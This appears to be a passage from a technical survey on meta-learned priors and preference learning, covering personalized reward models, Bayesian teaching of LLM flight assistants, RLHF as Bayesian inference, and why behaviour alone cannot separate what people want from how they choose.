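Error is again measured as divergence from the reference that knew the true prior. The network's error grew about 20 times larger when it was given 15 datasets instead of 10, although the extra datasets came from the same prior. The researchers think the main cause is that the input was longer than any in training. The simplest remedy is to discard the extra datasets, but the user has to know how many the network can handle.

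A test on real weather data revealed a more serious problem. The network had to predict air temperatures in Central Europe, and the earlier datasets came from the same area at other times. When it trained on data from all of 2019, adding two earlier datasets improved the log loss on new data from −2.02 to −2.33 (lower is better), with a similar gain on data from 2020. But when it trained on the first half of 2019 and was tested on the second half, adding the two datasets raised the log loss from −0.39 to 7.13 and the mean squared error from 0.007 to 1.254.

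The earlier datasets still helped on the validation data, which came from the last two weeks of June. The network had apparently learned relationships between datasets that held from January to June but no longer held afterwards. A version whose architecture ignored the order of the earlier datasets was harmed much less, with a log loss of −0.20, though it too would have done better without them.

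### Choosing the family of priors

This approach lets people change the prior without retraining the network, but the family of priors that the network can infer and the range within that family remain fixed. In the main experiment of Zhu and colleagues, every prior was normal, with variance 1 and the same centre for all eight weights. The network could infer that centre from earlier datasets, but it was not trained to infer a different centre for each weight.

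Such assumptions can be much weaker than a prior for a single task. Baxter's example is a learner that assumes only that some small set of useful features exists, then learns the features from the data. If no such set exists, any bias it learns will be poor.

For some problems, a simple family can cover every possible prior within a range. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies problems of this kind. For example, an insurer knows how many claims each of $n$ drivers made last year and wants to estimate each driver's underlying claim rate. A driver with three claims may be dangerous or just unlucky, and the other drivers' records help show which is more likely. The unknown prior is the distribution of rates among all drivers.

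For meta-training, Cannella and colleagues generate random priors by picking a few rates between 0 and a maximum $A$ and giving them random proportions. They prove that an ideal learner trained this way can adapt to any distribution of rates between 0 and $A$. Its squared error exceeds that of a learner who knew the true distribution by an amount that falls almost in proportion to $1/n$. The true distribution can be smooth even though the training priors contain only a few distinct rates, because the hyperprior only needs to give sufficient weight to priors that produce nearly the same data as the true one.

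The maximum $A$ is a stricter limit than the range of centres in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. A normal prior centred on 8 still allows a weight of 10, but every prior in this family gives zero probability to a rate above $A$. The ideal learner's estimate for a driver can never exceed $A$, however many claims the driver makes. By letting the range grow slowly with $n$, Cannella and colleagues also prove a similar result for distributions with no fixed maximum, provided that high rates are rare enough.

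The amount of data in training matters here too. If a network trained on 512 drivers receives data on 2,048, the theory predicts that each record will count only a quarter as much as it should when the network infers the prior. The extra error then stops shrinking, because the network learns about as much from 2,048 drivers as an ideal learner would from 512. In experiments with small sets of candidate priors, trained transformers discounted the evidence by almost exactly the predicted factor. This discounting is milder than the sudden failure in the experiment with extra datasets, possibly because these transformers receive no information about each item's position in the input.

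Users can also specify a prior directly instead of supplying earlier datasets. *PriorGuide* (2025) describes earlier networks that take the prior as an input, written as a histogram or a mixture of normal distributions, but these still need training on a chosen family of priors. *PriorGuide* avoids this by making the change only when the network is in use. Bayes' rule shows why such a change is possible in principle. If a network outputs a posterior based on an old prior, the posterior for a new prior is

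$$p_{\text{new}}(\theta \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\theta \mid x)\, \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)}.$$

This works only for possibilities that the old prior gave some weight. For any others, the formula divides by zero, and the network's output contains no information about how well they fit the data.

In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) use hierarchical inference to explain how people could learn many of the general assumptions that guide their learning, but hold that some must be innate. Similarly, a designer could add another level so that a network learns the range of its hyperprior, but that level would need its own assumptions.

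## What does a system trained to update on human feedback inherit?

A value learner rarely gets much data from any one person. A chatbot user may rate a handful of answers, and a traveller may book a few flights, so most of what the system concludes about either of them has to come from its prior. Meta-training can supply that prior by treating each person as a task. It also fixes the form that the learned preferences can take, and if that form is wrong, more feedback may not correct it.

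### Each user as a task

Chatbot developers often collect feedback as comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score. The Bradley–Terry model, an old formula from statistics, connects scores with choices. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

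$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent.

An ordinary reward model learns from everybody's comparisons pooled together and gives everyone the same scores. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, propose Meta Reward Modeling, which gives person $i$ a reward of their own:

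$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\, \phi_k(x, y).$$

Everyone shares the base reward functions $\phi_k$, and only the weights $w_i$ are personal. The inner loop starts every person at the same weights $w_0$ and takes a gradient step on that person's comparisons:

$$w_i = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_i(w_0).$$

The loss $L_i$ is the negative log-likelihood of the person's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. The outer loop then tests the adapted weights on the same person's other comparisons and uses the results to improve both $w_0$ and the base functions. This is MAML with most of the network frozen during the inner loop.

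Cai and colleagues used two datasets. PRISM contains ratings from 1,287 people who each had about six conversations with language models. The other contains the choices of 40 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. Half the people took part in meta-training, and the rest supplied only a few comparisons for the inner loop. The table shows how often each method predicted these new people's choices when it had 100 Reddit comparisons from each person in training.

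| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Best earlier personalized method | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer base network | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Most of the competing methods used the older base network, so the third row gives the fairer comparison. Guessing would be right half the time. On PRISM, the shared model beats guessing by 14.2 percentage points, and meta-learned personalization adds another 0.7. Nearly all of the system's improvement over guessing for a new person therefore comes from other people's feedback.

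The main experiments used two base functions, and adding more brought no noticeable gain, perhaps because the people in these datasets differ in only a few ways or gave too few comparisons for other differences to show. Two functions can capture little of individual taste, because only the balance between their weights affects the ranking. Doubling both weights makes the predictions more confident but doesn't change which answer scores higher. The pull towards $w_0$ is soft, as with MAML's starting weights. But if no mixture of the two functions can express a person's taste, the system cannot learn it until someone retrains the functions.

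### People who are hard to fit

An average over users hardly registers a failure on a few unusual ones. To counter this, Cai and colleagues multiply each person's outer-loop loss $L_i$ by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i - \tau}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold near the middle of the losses in the current batch and $\gamma$ sets how sharp the change is. With their setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, a person whose loss is 1 above the threshold counts at 88 per cent of full weight, and a person 1 below it at 12 per cent.

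The benefit was small. For the worst-scoring tenth of new PRISM users, accuracy was 37.9 per cent with this weighting and 37.2 per cent without it, a gap smaller than the variation between random splits of the users. Without meta-learning, it was 36.1 per cent. All three figures are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, partly because each person supplied only a few test conversations, so some users would score badly by chance even if everyone were equally predictable. Concentrating training on the hardest tenth of users reduced accuracy both overall and for the worst-scoring users.

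A high loss can also come from either a person with consistent but rare tastes or one who answers carelessly. The weighting does not distinguish between them, although the system can learn something useful only from the first.

These experiments provide little evidence about people from a different population. Cai and colleagues divided the users at random, so the new people resembled those in meta-training. A system that adapts well to them might still do badly with people from a country or age group that the dataset left out.

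### When a strong prior pays

The argument for a strong prior is clearest when feedback is detailed but scarce. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a learner watches someone perform a task and infers the reward function the person seems to follow. A few demonstrations are consistent with a huge number of reward functions, especially if the learner sees only images.

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies MAML to this problem by meta-training the starting weights of a reward network. It assumes throughout that a demonstrator takes a path $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the path's total reward. The demonstrator is therefore more likely to take better paths but can make mistakes.

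In one experiment, an agent in a simulated house had to fetch an object and carry it to another place. After five demonstrations, it succeeded in 52 per cent of new tasks when its reward network started from meta-trained weights, compared with 42 per cent when the network was trained from scratch. In houses not used in meta-training, the figures were 56 and 48 per cent. Before any demonstrations of the new task, the meta-trained network's success rate was 6 per cent in familiar houses and 4 per cent in new ones. The prior was thus almost useless by itself, but it helped the network learn more from each demonstration.

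The advantage shrank as data accumulated. In a simpler world viewed from above, a network trained from scratch caught up after about 20 demonstrations. But a learner without a strong prior would fail a person who will never give that many.

### Imitating an ideal Bayesian assistant

A designer can write down an ideal learner and train a network to copy it, instead of letting the network acquire a prior from many users. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to an assistant that recommends flights.

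A conversation has five rounds. In each round the assistant sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, and the user then reveals which flight they prefer. The users are simulated. Each has a list of four weights $\theta$, one per feature, and values a flight with features $o$ at

$$U(o, \theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \theta_k\, o_k.$$

Every weight is $-1$, $-0.5$, $0$, $0.5$ or $1$. Excluding the user who is indifferent to everything leaves $5^4 - 1 = 624$ possible users. The ideal assistant starts by treating all 624 as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently and bases its next recommendation on the average weights of those who remain.

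Even this assistant cannot identify every user within five rounds, because five choices among three flights have only $3^5 = 243$ possible outcomes, fewer than the number of users. After those rounds, it picked the user's preferred flight 81 per cent of the time.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on the assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, from ten conversations per user. They trained other copies on the users' true choices. The table gives accuracy after the fifth round, and guessing would score 33 per cent.

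| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on true choices | Trained on the assistant's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The ideal assistant's recommendations, even with their mistakes, work better as training targets than the user's true choices, probably because they are much easier to learn from when data is limited. A user's first few choices are very noisy targets because they depend on weights the model can't know yet, while the ideal assistant's recommendations depend only on what the model has also seen. In theory, enough training on true choices should also lead to Bayesian forecasts, by the same argument as for the coins.

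The skill carried over to other tasks. Without further training, the Gemma model taught by the assistant reached 66 per cent on hotel recommendations, up from 37 per cent for the original model. On a shopping task with real products, where nobody could write down an ideal assistant, it scored 73 per cent, up from 54 per cent. It also handled flights described by up to eight features.

### Beliefs inside the trained model

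In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what the models had learned from this training. They kept the task of three options, five rounds and four features, and focused on Gemma. The model taught by the assistant made the same recommendation as the assistant in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained on true choices. When it disagreed with the assistant, it also favoured the assistant's second choice over the last more strongly, giving them average probabilities of 52 and 17 per cent, compared with 48 and 26 per cent for the other model.

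Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs by training *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activations. From the middle layers onwards, the probes could approximately recover the ideal assistant's beliefs about each weight. Their estimates diverged from those beliefs by an average of about 0.25 for the model taught by the assistant and 0.40 for the other. Assuming that all five weights were equally likely would have given a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature.

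A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's beliefs directly. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the ideal assistant was most confident that, say, the user preferred low prices. They then blended this average into the model's activations across eight layers and checked whether its recommendation changed exactly when the ideal assistant's would have. The model taught by the ideal assistant scored 0.77 on this test, and the other model scored 0.52, close to chance. Moving the first model's beliefs into the second raised the second's score only to 0.61, so better beliefs account for part of the difference and better use of them for the rest.

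The researchers also fed the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. For the model taught by the assistant, this raised agreement only from 0.84 to 0.86, which suggests that its remaining errors come mostly from inaccurate beliefs. Agreement for the other model rose from 0.69 to 0.78.

The fine-tuned model thus seems to have inherited the teacher's categories along with its behaviour. But the probes tested only for quantities that the teacher uses, so they could not have detected a belief about a preference that the teacher cannot express.

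### A preference the teacher cannot represent

The ideal assistant is ideal only for the world that Qiu and colleagues built for it. Each of its assumptions excludes some real travellers.

| The teacher's assumption | A traveller who breaks it |
|---|---|
| Only the listed features matter | Someone who avoids a particular airline |
| Each weight has one of five values | Someone who minds stops three times as much as price |
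| A flight's value is a weighted sum of its features | Someone who likes to leave at midday |
| Preferences stay constant | Someone whose employer starts paying for the tickets |
| Users always choose the flight they value most | Someone who misreads a price |

The midday traveller shows what can go wrong. Suppose three flights leave at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale from early to late and are otherwise identical, and the traveller always picks the one at 0.5. Take a learner with the same five weights for departure time, all equally likely at first. To be generous, let it allow for mistakes by assuming *softmax* choice with a sharpness of 4, which means that a traveller with weight $\theta$ picks a flight leaving at time $t$ with probability proportional to $e^{4\theta t}$. The probability of picking the middle flight is then

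$$\frac{e^{2\theta}}{1 + e^{2\theta} + e^{4\theta}} = \frac{1}{e^{-2\theta} + 1 + e^{2\theta}}.$$

The probability of choosing midday is 0.333 for a weight of 0, 0.245 for a weight of 0.5 or $-0.5$, and 0.117 for a weight of 1 or $-1$. Every midday choice therefore counts as evidence that the traveller doesn't care about time.

| Rounds | Belief that the traveller is indifferent to time | Forecast that they will pick midday again |
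|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.996 | 0.33 |

The learner becomes almost certain that the traveller is indifferent, which is false. Its forecast for the middle flight cannot exceed one third, because the denominator in the formula is at least 3 whatever the weight. A finer grid of weights or a different sharpness would not help. An indifferent traveller would pick the middle flight 20 times in a row only about once in 3.5 billion cases, but Bayes' rule compares the possibilities only with one another, and the others fit even worse.

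The error can also affect features that the learner models properly. Suppose the midday flight is also the most expensive in every round, with a scaled price of 1 while the others have 0. After five rounds, the same learner, with the same five weights for price, assigns a probability above 0.99 to the traveller liking high fares.

This calculation describes an idealized learner, not the language model that Qiu and colleagues trained. Their exact assistant would go wrong even faster, since it allows for no mistakes, so a single midday choice would eliminate every weight except zero. The language model might do better, because it handled features absent from its fine-tuning and its pretraining text presumably mentions that people dislike leaving at three in the morning. Neither study tested the model on a preference for the middle of a range.

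The tests show one inherited assumption, that a user's preferences stay constant. When Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the order of the earlier rounds, the model's agreement with the ideal assistant did not change significantly. This behaviour is correct if preferences are constant, but if a traveller's tastes changed halfway through, it would give outdated choices as much weight as recent ones.

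### Simulated users and real ones

A teacher that assumes people make no errors in their choices performs much worse when they do. When Tsvilodub and colleagues made one of each simulated user's choices random, the share of cases in which the exact assistant picked the flight the user truly preferred fell from 81 to 68 per cent. With three random choices, it fell to 42 per cent. With one random choice, the fine-tuned model agreed with the assistant about as often as before, so it presumably made many of the same errors.

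Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. The participants stated their preferences and then chose from five sets of flights. The ideal assistant and all the language models predicted the participants' choices less accurately than those of simulated users, largely because the participants' choices did not always match their stated preferences.

With human users, the models that had not been fine-tuned did surprisingly well after one round but learned nothing from later rounds. This is probably because real people are more alike than the simulated users. Among the simulated users who care about price, half prefer to pay more. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untaught models often just assume that everyone wants the cheapest option, which is a good prior for real people but useless for the simulated users. Bayesian teaching from a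 uniform prior made the models better at learning about individuals, but the taught models outperformed the originals on human users in only some model families.

The models trained to imitate the exact assistant did better with people than the assistant itself did. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the models' greater tolerance of noise. The models may also have kept some of what they knew about travellers from pretraining. Either way, they did not inherit all of the assistant's rigidity.

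### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

Flight assistants and personal reward models are fairly special cases. Developers usually adapt a language model to feedback by fine-tuning it to produce text that a reward model scores highly, while penalizing it for moving too far from the pretrained model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this procedure is itself a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior.

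Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the pretrained model gives to a text $x$, and $r(x)$ the text's reward. Fine-tuning looks for a new model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

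with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $r(x)$ and putting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$ and the second is optimal when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the ideal result of fine-tuning. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with a prior $\pi_0$ multiplied by a factor for the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's states.

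Suppose the pretrained model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and B's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds against B shrink by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and B's probability rises to 0.45. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises above 0.999. Without the penalty, the ideal model would always give B, and the prior would have no influence.

The analogy is limited because the prior here covers texts, not what people might want as the thermostat's did. Fine-tuning also treats the reward as fixed and does not correct it. Korbak and colleagues say that they take the reward model as given, although it is only a proxy for people's preferences and people often disagree. In two well-known projects, pairs of annotators agreed only 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

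The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is not the probability of any observation, and Fan (2026) calls it a pseudo-likelihood in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the data and the model of how they arose determine the strength of the evidence, but here a developer sets it by choosing $\beta$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a strong KL penalty produces a modest update, while a weak one amounts to taking the reward as almost absolute truth. It adds that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. Fan also notes that common algorithms optimize approximations of $J$ and may never reach $\pi^*$.

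Meta-training can enter this procedure through the reward. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) trains an extra reward term on 64 auxiliary tasks, then freezes it and adds it to the ordinary reward. In theory, the term's form lets it change how fast a model learns without changing which behaviour is best, so any bias it inherits from the auxiliary tasks should affect only the path of learning. But the trained term meets this condition only approximately, and Chu reports that the deviation improved results. Some of the inherited bias therefore seems to reach the final model.

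The formula also shows how much the pretrained model can limit the effect of reward. If $\pi_0$ gave a text zero probability, no reward could raise it. Language models never compute a probability of exactly zero, so in theory a large enough reward can always overcome the pretrained model's preference. An answer with a probability of one in a billion would become as likely as one that the model gives almost every time if its reward were higher by $\beta \ln 10^9$, or about $20.7\beta$. Chu used $\beta = 0.004$, so the reward would need to be only 0.08 higher.

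But fine-tuning usually learns from answers the model itself produces. An answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly never appear in training, so its high reward will have no effect. This is consistent with Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, where different fine-tuning methods led to nearly the same updates when good answers were well within the range of what the model already produced, and to different updates when they were not. As with the agent that never tried lever C, a prior can determine which feedback the system receives, even if feedback could easily overturn that prior in theory.

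## Can the learner also learn how people's choices relate to what they want?

The ideal flight assistant of Qiu and colleagues assumed that travellers always choose the flight they value most. This is a human model, an assumption about how people's choices and feedback relate to what they want. Designers usually write the human model by hand, and real people systematically depart from it. A system meta-trained on many people cannot learn this model from their behaviour alone, because no amount of behaviour determines both what people want and how they go about getting it.

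### Three people who act alike

Suppose someone turns the thermostat up whenever the house is cold and down whenever it is hot. At least three explanations fit.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | In a cold house | In a hot house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Picks the action that serves the goal best | Turns it up | Turns it down |
| Discomfort | Picks the action that serves the goal worst, by mistake | Turns it up | Turns it down |
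| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Turns it up | Turns it down |

A helpful thermostat would keep the house comfortable for the first person and uncomfortable for the second, and nothing it did would matter to the third.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A learner sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$. And if $-p$ is the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its opposite, then

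$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so the perfectly mistaken person with opposite goals always fits as well as the original.

The proof assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a milder ambiguity, in which behaviour determines the reward only up to an adjustment that depends on the person's situation, even when the planner is known. Watching the person in more environments can reduce this ambiguity, but it cannot separate the planner from the reward.

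Each observation is equally probable under $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$, so a Bayesian learner's odds between them never change. If the thermostat starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the household wants comfort, the odds will still be 99 to 1 however many dial turns it observes. The coin forecasters' soft leanings faded with evidence, but the thermostat's leaning stays as strong as the designer or the meta-training made it.

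An assistant could do very badly whatever policy it follows. Its regret is how far its result falls short of the best possible one, and some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes that regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible under any policy and any reward function.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward function. In the simplest pair that fits a person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function gives the policy $\pi$. A few more lines of code can turn $\pi$ into an explanation in which the person has no goals and just follows $\pi$, or one in which their only goal is to follow $\pi$. These *degenerate* explanations are therefore at most a small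 constant longer than the simplest one.

An explanation that most people would accept is probably much longer, though this is a conjecture. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect on wine is weaker. A sensible account of a person contains more information than the policy alone, but the shortest program that generates human behaviour might still use goals and biases to do so. In that case, a preference for simplicity would favour the sensible account over the degenerate ones, but only by that small constant.

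A preference for shorter descriptions would still be unreliable for distinguishing a person from someone who has the opposite wants and always chooses what they want least. The two descriptions differ by a pair of minus signs, and which one is shorter depends on conventions, such as whether the programming language describes choice as maximising a reward or minimising a cost.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the person with no goals, because following a habit is quick to compute. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function permits a reward of zero everywhere, and limiting only the complexity of the planner permits the person whose goal is to do what $\pi$ prescribes. Requiring the reward function and planner to be equally complex excludes these cases but allows mixtures, such as a person who acts from habit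 in half of all situations.

### Learning the planner as a network

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested how much a few added assumptions would help. One of their examples is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student plans well, apart from random slips, cannot tell that the student underestimated the work. It might conclude that the student likes writing late into the night.

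The simulated demonstrators moved around small grid maps, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator planned optimally. Two overvalued immediate rewards, and only one of these foresaw its own future temptation. Another looked only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended and the other underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best.

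The learned planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Its layers imitate the steps of value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. Because the network is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust its weights to match a demonstrator's behaviour when the rewards are known. With the weights fixed, gradient descent can instead adjust the rewards.

Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on all similar maps. This does not rule out the perfectly mistaken demonstrator, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the rewards on 7,000 of 8,000 maps. It used those maps to learn a model of how the demonstrator plans, then used this planner to infer the rewards on the rest. In the other version, the learner was given no rewards, and the researchers assumed that demonstrators were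 close to optimal. They first trained the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together.

The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over the demonstrators in each group.

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
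| Network, assumes noisy choices | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learns planner from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learns planner from a random start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner with one fixed assumption | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average when all the methods used the same kind of network. But the network only approximates planning. For the six demonstrators without noise, an exact planning algorithm did better than the learned planners, even though its assumption was wrong for five of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Their full results support this only for demonstrators without noise. With noise, the exact planner's score fell by half, which matters because real people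 make random errors.

The version with a random start illustrates the ambiguity. On new maps with the walls moved, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves correctly 72 per cent of the time, more often than any other method, but its inferred rewards were almost worthless. The exact planner predicted only 26 per cent of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, but its inferred rewards yielded 98 per cent of the maximum. A developer who selected a human model by how well it predicts behaviour would therefore have chosen the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

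A similar problem arises with models of real people. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) considers networks that predict people's choices in tasks with rewards. Such a network may predict almost as well without the rewards as input even if the people relied on them, because people's earlier choices can already reflect the rewards they received.

### How accurate the human model must be

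No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters how much a model's errors distort what we infer people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. The discouraging result is that when actions vary continuously, a human model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

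The encouraging result needs an assumption about how behaviour varies with reward. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead someone who prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Then, if $\theta^*$ describes the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\text{real behaviour} \,\|\, \text{modelled behaviour})\bigr],$$

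where $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. Experiments with simulated biases and with people playing a lunar landing game agreed with this. But Hong and colleagues take for granted that the data would identify the reward if the human model were right. The bound reassures only someone who already knows that the model is close, and behaviour alone cannot establish that.

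*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. A learner can also be wrong about what options a person had. Someone who eats burnt toast because the only other bread is mouldy may seem to like burnt toast. In the most extreme case that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes, the learner updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

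### A prior over agents

Another approach is to meta-train a network to predict people without dividing them into a planner and a reward. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) did this with artificial agents. Its network, ToMnet, treats each agent as a task. One part summarizes the agent's past episodes in a short list of numbers, another follows the current episode, and a third predicts what the agent will do next. The weights act as a prior because they store what the training agents have in common. The summary adds what ToMnet has learned about one agent.

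In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the coin's Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Some populations consisted of agents that nearly always repeated one action, and others of more varied agents. After seeing an agent move left once, an ideal observer trained on the most repetitive population (with a setting of 0.01) would give another left move a probability of

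$$\frac{0.01 + 1}{5 \times 0.01 + 1} \approx 0.96.$$

With the most varied population (a setting of 3), the probability would be only 0.25. ToMnet's predictions were close to the ideal ones. It predicted agents from its own training population best, and when trained on a mixture of two populations, it learned to account for both.

Other agents sought one of four objects. ToMnet's summaries grouped them by favourite object, although it wasn't explicitly trained to infer rewards. When a fifth of the agents were heavily penalised for moving, ToMnet inferred a preference more strongly from a long detour to an object than from a short walk. It also predicted that agents would act on false beliefs, returning to an object's old location if the object had moved while they weren't looking, even when ToMnet's training had included no such moves.

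Some agents could not see the maze, so their behaviour gave no sign of which object they preferred. For these agents, ToMnet's summary of the preference fell back on the prior. A network trained on people would presumably attribute the preferences typical of its training population to anyone whose circumstances hide their own. An example is a customer who can afford only one of the products on offer.

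The network would also inherit that population's shared mistakes. If everyone in training bought whatever stood at eye level, the network would predict this well, but nothing in its training would show whether people liked those products or were choosing badly. Rabinowitz and colleagues could check ToMnet's groupings only because they had chosen the agents' rewards. To make ToMnet report agents' beliefs, they had to train it on beliefs the agents had reported, and they note that such direct access is unavailable in the real world.

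The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science, Neuroscience, and AI*, cite an estimate that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet's method to agents working in teams and, like ToMnet, stores a prior over types of agent in the network's weights.

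### Learned human models in working assistants

The most convincing recent success uses a human model learned from very little data. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without being told which of more than $10^{400}$ possible designs they want. The researchers trained the assistant in an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant share one reward function but only the person knows it at the start. Training required a simulated person, so they compared eight human models.

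Two of the models were reinforcement learning agents that built houses as efficiently as they could. Three imitated recordings of real players, and three combined imitation with planning. The table compares the best model of each kind. Cross-entropy measures the error in predicting the actions of people building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
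|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The efficient builder was much faster than real people and predicted them badly. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated, so it built too slowly. Combining the two gave realistic behaviour both in single actions and over longer stretches of building, and the combined models also seemed to produce the best assistants. In a study with real players, the resulting assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

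The imitation data came from only 18 episodes by five people, but the researchers had shown these people a blueprint of the house to build. The researchers supplied the goal and had to learn only how people pursue it, as in the better version of Shah and colleagues' learner. This works for building a house, but it is much harder to specify a good career or a fair compromise in advance and then record how someone pursues it.

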